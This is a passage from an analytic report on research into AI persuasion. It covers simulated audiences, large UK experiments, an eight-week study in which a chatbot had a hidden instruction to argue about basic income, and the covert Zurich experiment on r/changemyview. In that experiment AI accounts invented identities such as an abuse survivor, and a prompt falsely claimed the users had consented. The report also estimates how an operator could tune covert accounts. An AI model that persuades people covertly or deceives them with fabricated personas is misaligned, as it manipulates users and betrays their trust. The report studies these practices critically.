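The results also don't show how much adaptation helped, because the comparison runs had no campaign at all. Measuring that would require running the same campaign with a manager that never revised its instructions. IO Factory does provide a complete record of who posted what, who saw it and which opinions then changed, a record that investigators of real campaigns rarely have.

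### Whether simulated people react like real ones

The main objection to all of these experiments is that a simulated voter is a language model imitating a voter, and what persuades it may not persuade a real one. A model trained on such an audience might learn only the audience's quirks, as Meta's advertising model did with its scoring model.

El and Zou have some evidence against this. They showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after text-feedback training and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But El and Zou tested only the sales setting, and the participants weren't spending their own money. They also cite work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer (2024), in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at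 0.85 with the measured effects. That is a strong result, but it is easier to predict which of many varied experiments had large effects than to rank 20 similar messages about a road tax.

Simulated readers are only a little better than chance at predicting which replies will earn a delta, the mark r/changemyview users give to a reply that changed their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta from the poster. Eight language models read each reply in the role of the poster and judged whether it had changed their view. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time and the worst about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

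Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a stranger's reaction depends on much that isn't in the text. But the models also responded to different features than people did. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. Confident wording helped persuade people but had no clear effect on the models. An operator who screened drafts on simulated readers might therefore discard the fresh arguments that would have worked best. Asking several models wouldn't necessarily help, because they agreed with each other considerably more than with the human authors.

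Simulated audiences can give realistic answers without accurately predicting persuasion. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three older, small models imitate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. Giving the models examples of real people's answers improved the individual predictions but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The models also exaggerated the link between belief and action, which had a correlation of 0.11 among the human participants and 0.39 in one model's simulated answers.

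Simulated people are also too patient. Liang Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. A language model read part of a conversation and wrote the customer's next message, which another model compared with the real one. The simulation was accurate for customers who went on to buy. Among those who didn't, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made the simulated customers less keen overall, but they still didn't lose interest in the same conversations as the real customers.

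Simulators differ in how closely they match real users. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that real chatbot users pushed back 20.5% of the time when the chatbot challenged their opinion and 8.2% of the time when it endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so it would be useless for learning which replies provoke an argument. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to the human pattern. Researchers can only tell whether a simulator is realistic by comparing it with real people.

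## Persuasion experiments with people who agreed to take part

Conversations with AI models can change people's political opinions considerably, at least when people have agreed to talk. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 positions on issues such as housing, health care and immigration. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

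A conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on average across every version of the models and instructions. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

GPT-4o was more persuasive in a conversation than in a single message. A 200-word message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it by about 9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. A post by an automated account is more like the single message, unless someone replies and the account continues the conversation.

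### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested several ways to make a model more persuasive. The table shows the size of the effect without each method and how much the method added.

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
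| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The figure for computing power is projected from the trend across models. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, so size was not decisive. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

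The reward model is the part of the study closest to live persuasion testing. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This is like choosing the best of 20 messages about the road tax, except that the score is the predicted opinion change instead of a count of responses.

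Choosing replies this way made conversations with open models about a third more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

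Learning from opinions is expensive. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for testing advertisements, 56,283 responses would cost about $140,000, and a nine-minute conversation may well cost more than $2.50. The researchers also ran the loop only once, so they did not measure what further rounds would add.

A simpler method, training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, had no detectable benefit. The winner's curse may be one reason, because a conversation can look persuasive when the participant was simply easy to persuade.

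The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their conversations. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Some well-known persuasion techniques worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One was moral reframing, or presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

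GPT-4o made more claims when instructed to use facts, but 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model making so many claims may run out of reliable facts.

The false claims may not have helped persuade anyone. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the result differs from that of the Old Bailey simulation, where fabrication was one of the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the simulated juror.

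Combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated this on data they had not used to pick the combination, so picking the best-performing one shouldn't have inflated the estimate. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

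### Tailoring arguments to one person

In the British experiments, telling the model about the participant added only 0.4 points, even when the information included the participant's own reasons for their view. People worry about personalised persuasion partly because an automated account can read someone's old posts before replying to them.

A smaller experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), found a larger benefit. In it, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person was randomly assigned a side to argue. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

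GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents without them. It raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 26% to 161%. For example, if half of the people who debated a human ended above some level of agreement, an 81% increase in the odds would mean that about 64% of those who debated GPT-4 ended above it. Neither GPT-4 without the details nor humans with them were detectably more or less persuasive than humans without them.

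The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. The difference between personalised GPT-4 and GPT-4 without the details was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Personalised GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences at each stage, so picking the right argument may have mattered more than in a conversation with room for several. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British result deserves the most weight on personalisation because the sample was much larger, and it suggests a real but small benefit.

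Arguing with people can also backfire. Salvi and colleagues found that, in every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue. An automated account that provokes someone into defending their opinion might strengthen that opinion in the same way, although people on social media choose their own side.

How well models compare with human persuaders depends on what the humans do. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three policies and found practically no difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models were more persuasive than expert humans when both had to argue in text.

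### Effect per conversation and rate of exposure

Experiments like these measure the effect per conversation among people who have one. Predicting the effect on a whole town also requires the rate of exposure, which is the share of people who encounter the persuasive message at all:

average effect on everyone = rate of exposure × average effect on people exposed

Suppose the town voting on the road tax has 20,000 voters. If automated accounts hold long conversations with 200 of them and raise support in that group by 10 percentage points, the tax gains 20 supporters. If the accounts instead write posts that 10,000 voters see, and raise support among them by 0.2 percentage points, the tax also gains 20 supporters.

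Hackenburg and colleagues call exposure a "critical bottleneck" because it is unclear how many people would sustain a demanding political conversation with an AI model outside a survey. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning this persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than having it.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

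Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured exposure and persuasion in the same field experiment. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Those who did were somewhat more Democratic and more interested in politics than registered voters in general.

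Participants used the assistant for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- For 1,106 people, the assistant had no such instruction.
- The other 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

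The assistant had a hidden instruction to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. It could then add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. People who were neutral about the policy got arguments for or against it at random. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it relates to many everyday questions about money and work. AI companies have also shown interest in the policy, so one of them might plausibly want to influence users' views on it.

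The final survey asked three questions about basic income, and 2,566 people answered them. The table shows how far each treatment moved people towards the side the assistant had argued for.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
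| 95% confidence interval (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The effect of the hidden persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero on the attitude scale. It was not distinguishable from zero in the hypothetical vote, which was on payments of $1,500 a month and counted neutral answers as votes against. Weekly surveys detected no effect during the eight weeks and showed no clear sign that one was building.

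### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. They made these changes for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the topic. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

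Even with these changes, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. More heated subjects would have offered fewer openings, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the service concerned the 2026 midterms. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude chatbot were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01%.

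Low exposure accounts for only part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. If the 60% who encountered the topic had moved by the full 0.36, the average for the whole group would have been about 0.2. If the whole effect came from that 60%, their average shift was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.60). Velez and colleagues get 0.068 because they count only people for whom the assistant argued its assigned side, a share that the hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. Both estimates are less than a fifth of the shift among people who had the open conversation.

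The hidden arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Arguments against the policy often began with a concession that it had benefits, and the effect was smaller among supporters, who received those arguments, than among opponents (0.022 versus 0.057 standard deviations). If factual claims account for much of the persuasion, as the British experiments suggest, arguments this short can include few of them.

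Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people who had it answered the questions immediately afterwards, whereas people in the hidden-persuasion group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect per exposed person was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This estimate is only suggestive, because these people were not a random sample of the group. Fading would be unsurprising, though, since conversations with GPT-4o lost more than half of their effect within a month in the British experiments.

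Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

More exposure did not seem to shift opinions more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. However, the confidence interval includes increases as large as the treatment's average effect, so repetition may still matter.

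The assistant could persuade people. In a separate experiment on Prolific, a single conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the service's two models.

Before the main experiment, the researchers also tested a hidden instruction about another topic. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. People who got the one-sided version moved 0.17 standard deviations further towards its position than those who got the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 and no longer detectable. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when people spend a whole conversation on the topic.

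### What participants knew and noticed

Everyone in the eight-week experiment had given informed consent, and the researchers had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. The persuasion was still partly covert, because the assistant's instruction to argue about basic income was confidential. When the Zurich researchers posted on r/changemyview, users there did not know they were in a study and had received no warning.

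The ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. Velez and colleagues do not report telling participants about the hidden instruction afterwards. Salvi and colleagues told each participant at the end whether they had debated a person or GPT-4. About three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 had already guessed correctly.

Some participants in the eight-week experiment seem to have noticed the hidden persuasion. Compared with the control group, they rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher on bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Persuasion was far more obvious in the open conversation, which scored 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade than a conversation on an unrelated subject.

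Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to make hidden persuasion both effective and hard to detect. Arguing more often or more forcefully would reveal the persuasion and might drive customers to a competitor. Outsiders could also detect it by regularly asking the company's chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers had become more political. The general warning may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary customers, so a real company might be able to persuade slightly more without being noticed.

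### How far this applies to covert accounts

An operator of automated accounts can reach people more easily. The assistant had to wait for someone to ask about jobs or taxes, while an account can search for people already discussing the subject. The supporter of the road tax could find local threads about potholes and join them the same day.

The people in those threads may be harder to persuade, though. Velez and colleagues point out that most political conversations with a chatbot are probably with people who already follow politics closely, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. This is probably also true of people who argue about taxes online, although others may read the thread without posting. A typical reply is also closer in length to the assistant's brief remarks than to a nine-minute conversation.

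The operator also loses less if detected. A company caught manipulating its users could lose paying customers, while an operator who loses a British account can buy another phone verification for about ten cents. An operator can also make thirty accounts look like thirty neighbours who agree with each other. The eight-week experiment used a single assistant that everyone knew was software, so it didn't test how much this apparent agreement would add to persuasion.

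The assistant also did not learn from people's responses. Before the experiment, the researchers used software to rewrite the hidden instruction and test it on participants' earlier messages, looking for a version that brought up basic income often and naturally. They did not select for opinion change, and they did not alter the instruction once the eight weeks began. They did adjust the news digest and home page in response to live results, and the share of people exposed nearly doubled in the last three weeks.

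Operators of covert accounts could improve exposure in much the same way, because views and replies are easy to count. Improving the arguments is harder because it requires information about people's opinions. The British reward model used that information and made open models about a third more persuasive. As a rough comparison, the same relative gain would raise the hidden assistant's effect from 0.034 to about 0.045 standard deviations. Reaching everyone in the group instead of 60% would raise it from 0.034 to about 0.057, if the people it had missed were as easy to persuade as the rest.

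## The covert experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used automated accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. They told nobody on the forum about the experiment or that language models were writing the comments. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but it caused an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The main account of the results is therefore *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous summary the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running.

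A discussion on the forum starts when someone posts an opinion they hold but accept may be wrong. According to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), the poster must give at least 500 characters of reasoning, and other users then try to change the poster's mind. Every direct reply to the post, known as a top-level comment, must challenge some part of the opinion, though replies further down the thread may agree with it. A poster whose view has changed answers the successful comment with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. The forum shows each user's delta count beside their name.

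r/changemyview is unusually useful for studying persuasion because it has years of public statements from users about which arguments changed their minds. Most sites record only whether people liked a message.

### From a new post to a comment

The researchers used software for almost every step:

1. **Filter.** A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the web and excluded posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023, because the models' training data might not cover them.
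2. **Randomise.** The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions: generic, personalised or community-aligned. It balanced the conditions by topic and by how difficult the post was to read.
3. **Profile.** In the personalised condition only, a model read up to 100 of the poster's most recent posts and comments. It guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
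4. **Draft.** Models wrote 16 possible replies. Generic and personalised drafts came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Community-aligned drafts came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that earned deltas before the experiment.
5. **Rank.** Another model compared the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. **Post.** An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes and never less than ten.

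A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content before or shortly after it appeared. The instructions to one of the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The process used trial and error in two places. The community-aligned model had learned from arguments that other people had tried on the same forum. The tournament then selected among new drafts, but a language model judged them instead of people.

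A tournament like this may not improve the comments much. The best of the newer models that Chen, Chen and Li tested picked the delta-winning reply only 59% of the time. A draft has to win four rounds to come first out of 16. If the judge chose the better draft 59% of the time in each round, the best draft would win about 12% of tournaments, compared with 6% if the judge chose at random. A judge might do better when one draft is clearly the strongest, and worse when all 16 are similar.

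By their own description, the researchers compared three fixed methods by posting comments and measuring the response. They do not report using the deltas their accounts earned to choose or rewrite later comments.

AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' announcement, which says that the ethics commission had authorised arguments based on people's values. The researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments during the experiment. The moderators do not say why, so there is no evidence that early results prompted the switch.

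### Delta rates in the three conditions

The researchers counted how often a comment earned a delta and compared the rates with a baseline of top-level comments by human users. They also ranked each condition against every person who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. The "experts" in the table had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

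| Source of comments | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular commenters | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

Personalisation made no detectable difference. The personalised comments did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 7 points worse to 9 points better. A small benefit would fit the British results on personalisation. Even the generic comments could respond to each poster's own reasons, since every poster had just written at least a paragraph explaining them.

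The researchers report that users never voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence of successful disguise than it seems, because the forum's rules appear to discourage such accusations. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure users that Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts.

### Why the model trained on past winners did worst

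The community-aligned model had the most direct information about what works on r/changemyview, yet its comments received deltas about half as often as the generic comments. This difference could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good and each had about 160 posts, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time.

Even if the gap is real, the fine-tuning may not have caused it. The moderators objected that the researchers had used several models for different parts of the study, which makes results hard to interpret, as in this comparison. Three models wrote the generic drafts and only one wrote the community-aligned drafts, so the generic drafts probably varied more and gave the tournament more to choose from.

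Imitating successful messages is also an inefficient way to learn why they succeeded. A comment that earned a delta mostly resembles the unsuccessful comments around it in tone, length, use of the forum's jargon and other respects. A model trained to imitate it learns these shared features along with whatever changed the poster's mind. Meta's researchers avoided part of this problem by training their scoring model on pairs of advertisements, so it could learn from the differences. In the British experiments, training open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations had no detectable benefit.

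Writing like a typical user might even make an AI system less persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, championship debaters and other skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, apparently because they could produce more information faster. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human speed and human-length messages, experts who had practised against it could match it. A model that learns to sound like an ordinary Reddit user may learn to leave out some of the facts that would otherwise have made it persuasive.

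None of these explanations has much direct evidence. Testing them would require each comment's text, condition and result, but the public archive of comments does not identify the condition.

### Comparing the accounts with people

The most widely reported finding was that the accounts were three to six times as persuasive as people. That comparison has several problems, including that the researchers left out some posts.

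The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the results cover only 478. The researchers discarded the other 583, or 55%, because someone had later deleted them. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users deleted roughly half of all submissions on three popular Reddit advice forums, most of them within the first week.

Discarding these posts could still have distorted the results, because the deletions happened after the accounts had commented. If people who resent being contradicted tend to delete their posts, while people who enjoy the argument award a delta and leave theirs up, the remaining posts will make the comments look more successful than they were. The political scientist Munger calls this post-treatment bias in *do not worry about ethical implications* and suggests it could explain the whole effect. It could also distort the comparison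 between conditions, for example if personalised comments unsettled more people and led them to delete their posts. The researchers do not report how many posts each condition lost.

Deletion alone can't account for the entire gap between the accounts and the human baseline. If the three conditions were about the same size, the 478 remaining posts earned about 70 deltas. Even if the 583 discarded posts had earned none, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human baseline of 2.7%. The result for the community-aligned condition is less certain. If it lost the same share of posts as the others, its rate could be as low as 4%, which would be hard to distinguish from 2.7% with so few posts.

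The human baseline has a less obvious flaw. It pools all top-level comments by people, so a busy discussion counts for much more than a quiet one, whereas the accounts usually commented once per post and every post counted equally. If one post has 10 top-level comments by people, another has 90, and one comment on each earns a delta, the pooled human rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. An account that is exactly as persuasive as the average person and comments once on each post would have about a 10% chance of a delta on the first and a 1.1% chance on the second. Its expected rate would be about 5.6%, nearly three times the pooled human rate.

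How much this inflated the Zurich results depends on how unevenly people spread their comments across posts, and on whether posters in busy discussions award proportionally more deltas. Discussions on the forum can be long, and Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) report an average of 54 replies in *Winning Arguments*. A fairer test would compare each automated comment with human comments on the same post.

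Published success rates for people also vary widely. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), which uses data from the forum, describes 10–15% as typical for a counterargument. Compared with that figure, the generic and personalised accounts would be only slightly better than people, and the community-aligned ones slightly worse. The two rates may both be correct, since leaving out certain discussions or comments can produce a higher one, but "three to six times" depends heavily on which is used for comparison.

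The accounts also replied quickly. Tan and colleagues found that the order in which people join a discussion is related to who persuades the poster, and most people can't write a careful reply to every new post within about 15 minutes. The Zurich researchers say their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and a comment, but their summary gives no figures for this.

Munger also objects that the comparison ignores effort and truth. Few people will write 16 drafts for a stranger, and most regular users probably don't invent a life story to suit each argument. Munger therefore dismisses the percentile rankings as meaningless, which goes a little too far. The rankings do show that regular users rarely achieve such high rates, but not how well those users would do if they also wrote 16 drafts and felt free to lie. The researchers nevertheless described the 99th percentile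 as close to a threshold that experts associate with existential risks from AI.

### What a delta measures

A delta can mark a small change of mind. In a discussion the researchers use to illustrate the forum, a poster argues that schools should pay teachers more if their subjects are in high demand. The poster awards one delta to a commenter, with thanks for raising "factors that I previously ignored", and another to a commenter who suggests paying all teachers more. The poster doesn't say in either reply that they have given up their original opinion.

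Awarding a delta is also the customary way for a poster to thank a stranger for a good argument. The LessWrong post *how to not earn a delta change my view* describes research in which people who explained their views at greater length awarded more deltas. Its writer wonders whether they merely conceded minor points, since a longer explanation contains more of them.

Delta rates can't be converted into the opinion shifts that survey experiments report. One poster might move from 90 to 85 on a 100-point scale and another from 90 to 20, and each would award one delta. The 18% rate therefore doesn't show whether personalised comments were more or less effective than the British chatbot conversations.

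The researchers reported no follow-up with the posters, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. They also did not measure the effect on people who read the discussions without taking part, who would be the larger audience for most influence operations. The posters had come to the forum because they were willing to reconsider an opinion, whereas someone who complains about a road tax in a neighbourhood group has not invited anyone to change their mind.

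### Counts that do not match

Later reports give different totals from the researchers' summary.

| Source | What it counts |
|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | 1,061 posts that received a comment, of which 478 remained in the analysis |
| The Decoder | 1,783 comments and 137 deltas |
| Archive of comments released after the experiment | 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions |

Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives a rate of 7.7%, about half the average rate in the summary. The two calculations cover different comments, so the higher figure isn't necessarily wrong. If the 478 analyzed posts account for about 70 deltas, the remaining 1,300 or so comments received about 67, a rate of roughly 5%. Many of those comments were presumably on the discarded posts, which would fit the suspicion that discarding them raised the reported rates.

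Other explanations are possible. The researchers wrote the summary before the experiment ended, so the accounts may have posted some comments later. The total of 1,783 may also include replies further down a discussion, which would lower the rate per comment. But the archive contains only slightly more comments than discussions, so the accounts can't have posted many follow-up replies unless most of those replies are missing. The archive also includes comments from five Reddit forums, not only r/changemyview.

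These figures can't be reconciled from the public record without a list of every comment with its date, its condition, whether the post survived and whether the comment earned a delta. The 7.7% figure is still well above the 2.7% human baseline, but it is useful mainly as a caution against quoting 18% as the success rate of the whole operation. The 18% figure covers only the best of three conditions, after the removal of more than half the posts.

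### How long one forum takes to give an answer

The experiment also shows how slowly an operator would learn from a single forum. A poster either awards a delta to a comment or doesn't, so each post supplies only one yes-or-no result. The number of results needed to distinguish two methods follows from a standard formula:

comments per condition = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 80% power, meaning the study would detect a real difference of the given size four times out of five.

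For the generic and community-aligned rates of 16.8% and 9.0%, the formula gives about 290 comments per condition. The study had around 160, so it had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true difference that large. A significant result from a study this small also tends to be an overestimate, like a winning message's score, so the community-aligned model's true disadvantage may well be less than 7.8 points.

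Distinguishing the personalised rate of 18.0% from the generic rate of 16.8% would take about 15,700 comments per condition. The Zurich researchers collected 478 usable results in four months, or about 120 a month. At that pace, the first comparison would take five months and this one almost 22 years.

An operator who only wants to win more deltas doesn't need this much certainty. If the true rates were 18.0% and 16.8%, the method ahead after 160 comments each would be the better one about 61% of the time. Choosing the wrong one would mean about one fewer delta per 83 comments.

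The difficulty grows when the operator wants to refine the messages. Suppose an operator tests 20 styles of argument on 50 usable posts each. At the Zurich pace, those 1,000 posts would take more than eight months. If the styles' true success rates average 15% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the winning style will appear to succeed about 25% of the time, but its true rate will be about 16.4%, less than one and a half points above the average.

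The operator could get more data by counting upvotes or posting on many forums. Upvotes are a poorer proxy for persuasion because any reader can give them, and results from other forums are useful only if the same arguments work across forums. The operator could also train a model on the forum's past deltas, which requires no posting, as the researchers did for the community-aligned condition. Meta's advertising model learned from about 7 million pairs of texts, whereas the accounts on r/changemyview earned 137 deltas in total.

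These figures apply to small adjustments in method. Large differences take far fewer comments to detect. If an operator's accounts succeeded 3% of the time with one approach and 17% with another, about 70 comments using each would give the operator an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What the accounts wrote

Many of the comments relied on invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and a former surrogate mother.

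In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 archived comments to find out how typical these examples were. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each comment's use of identity, stance towards the poster and claims to authority.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Mentions a social identity in addressing the poster's argument | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
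| Either of these | 67.2% |
| Disagrees with, corrects or reframes the poster's argument | 93.3% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 72.6% |
| Cites outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Cites the writer's own experience | 64.7% |
| Cites formal training or professional expertise | 3.9% |

A language model has no personal experience of crime, work or family life, so if the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments relied partly on invented experiences. Claims of formal credentials were rare by comparison. The model usually made up more ordinary details, such as working in tech and knowing construction workers who understand social issues better than political analysts do.

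The accounts claimed an identity in 42.9% of the archived comments. The Decoder suggests that invented identities were part of the personalised condition. If each condition produced about a third of the comments, the generic or community-aligned models must also have made some of these claims, without any profile of the poster.

The 46.1% figure for mentions of identity doesn't show how many comments used something the software had inferred about the poster. Jaidka and Ahmed define the category as references to the poster's own characteristics, but their examples include a comment that merely mentions teenagers and another about relations between Americans and Europeans.

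The high rate of disagreement is also unsurprising, because the forum requires top-level comments to challenge the post. More interestingly, 72.6% of comments also conceded something. Many comments must have done both for the two figures to be this high.

Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the accounts wrote very differently from people. They cite earlier studies of the forum in which most human counterarguments made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. But they did not label human comments from the same discussions, and they describe doing so as a priority for future work. Some of the difference could come from the topics the accounts replied to, or from comparing top-level comments with replies further down. The accounts' comments were also fairly long, with a median of 226 words, which left more room for both a citation and an anecdote.

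The labels are uncertain. The researchers checked the identity labels on 100 comments and found no systematic errors. For authority and stance, they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme. Their most thorough check was of the labels for cognitive biases, such as treating a vivid example as proof that something is common. Two people reviewed 400 of the model's decisions, and the researchers revised the instructions in response. The model then agreed with the reviewers about 95% of the time on the same 400 cases, which Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge is an upper bound on its accuracy with new comments. The reviewers were also correcting the model's labels instead of labeling the comments from scratch, which tends to increase agreement.

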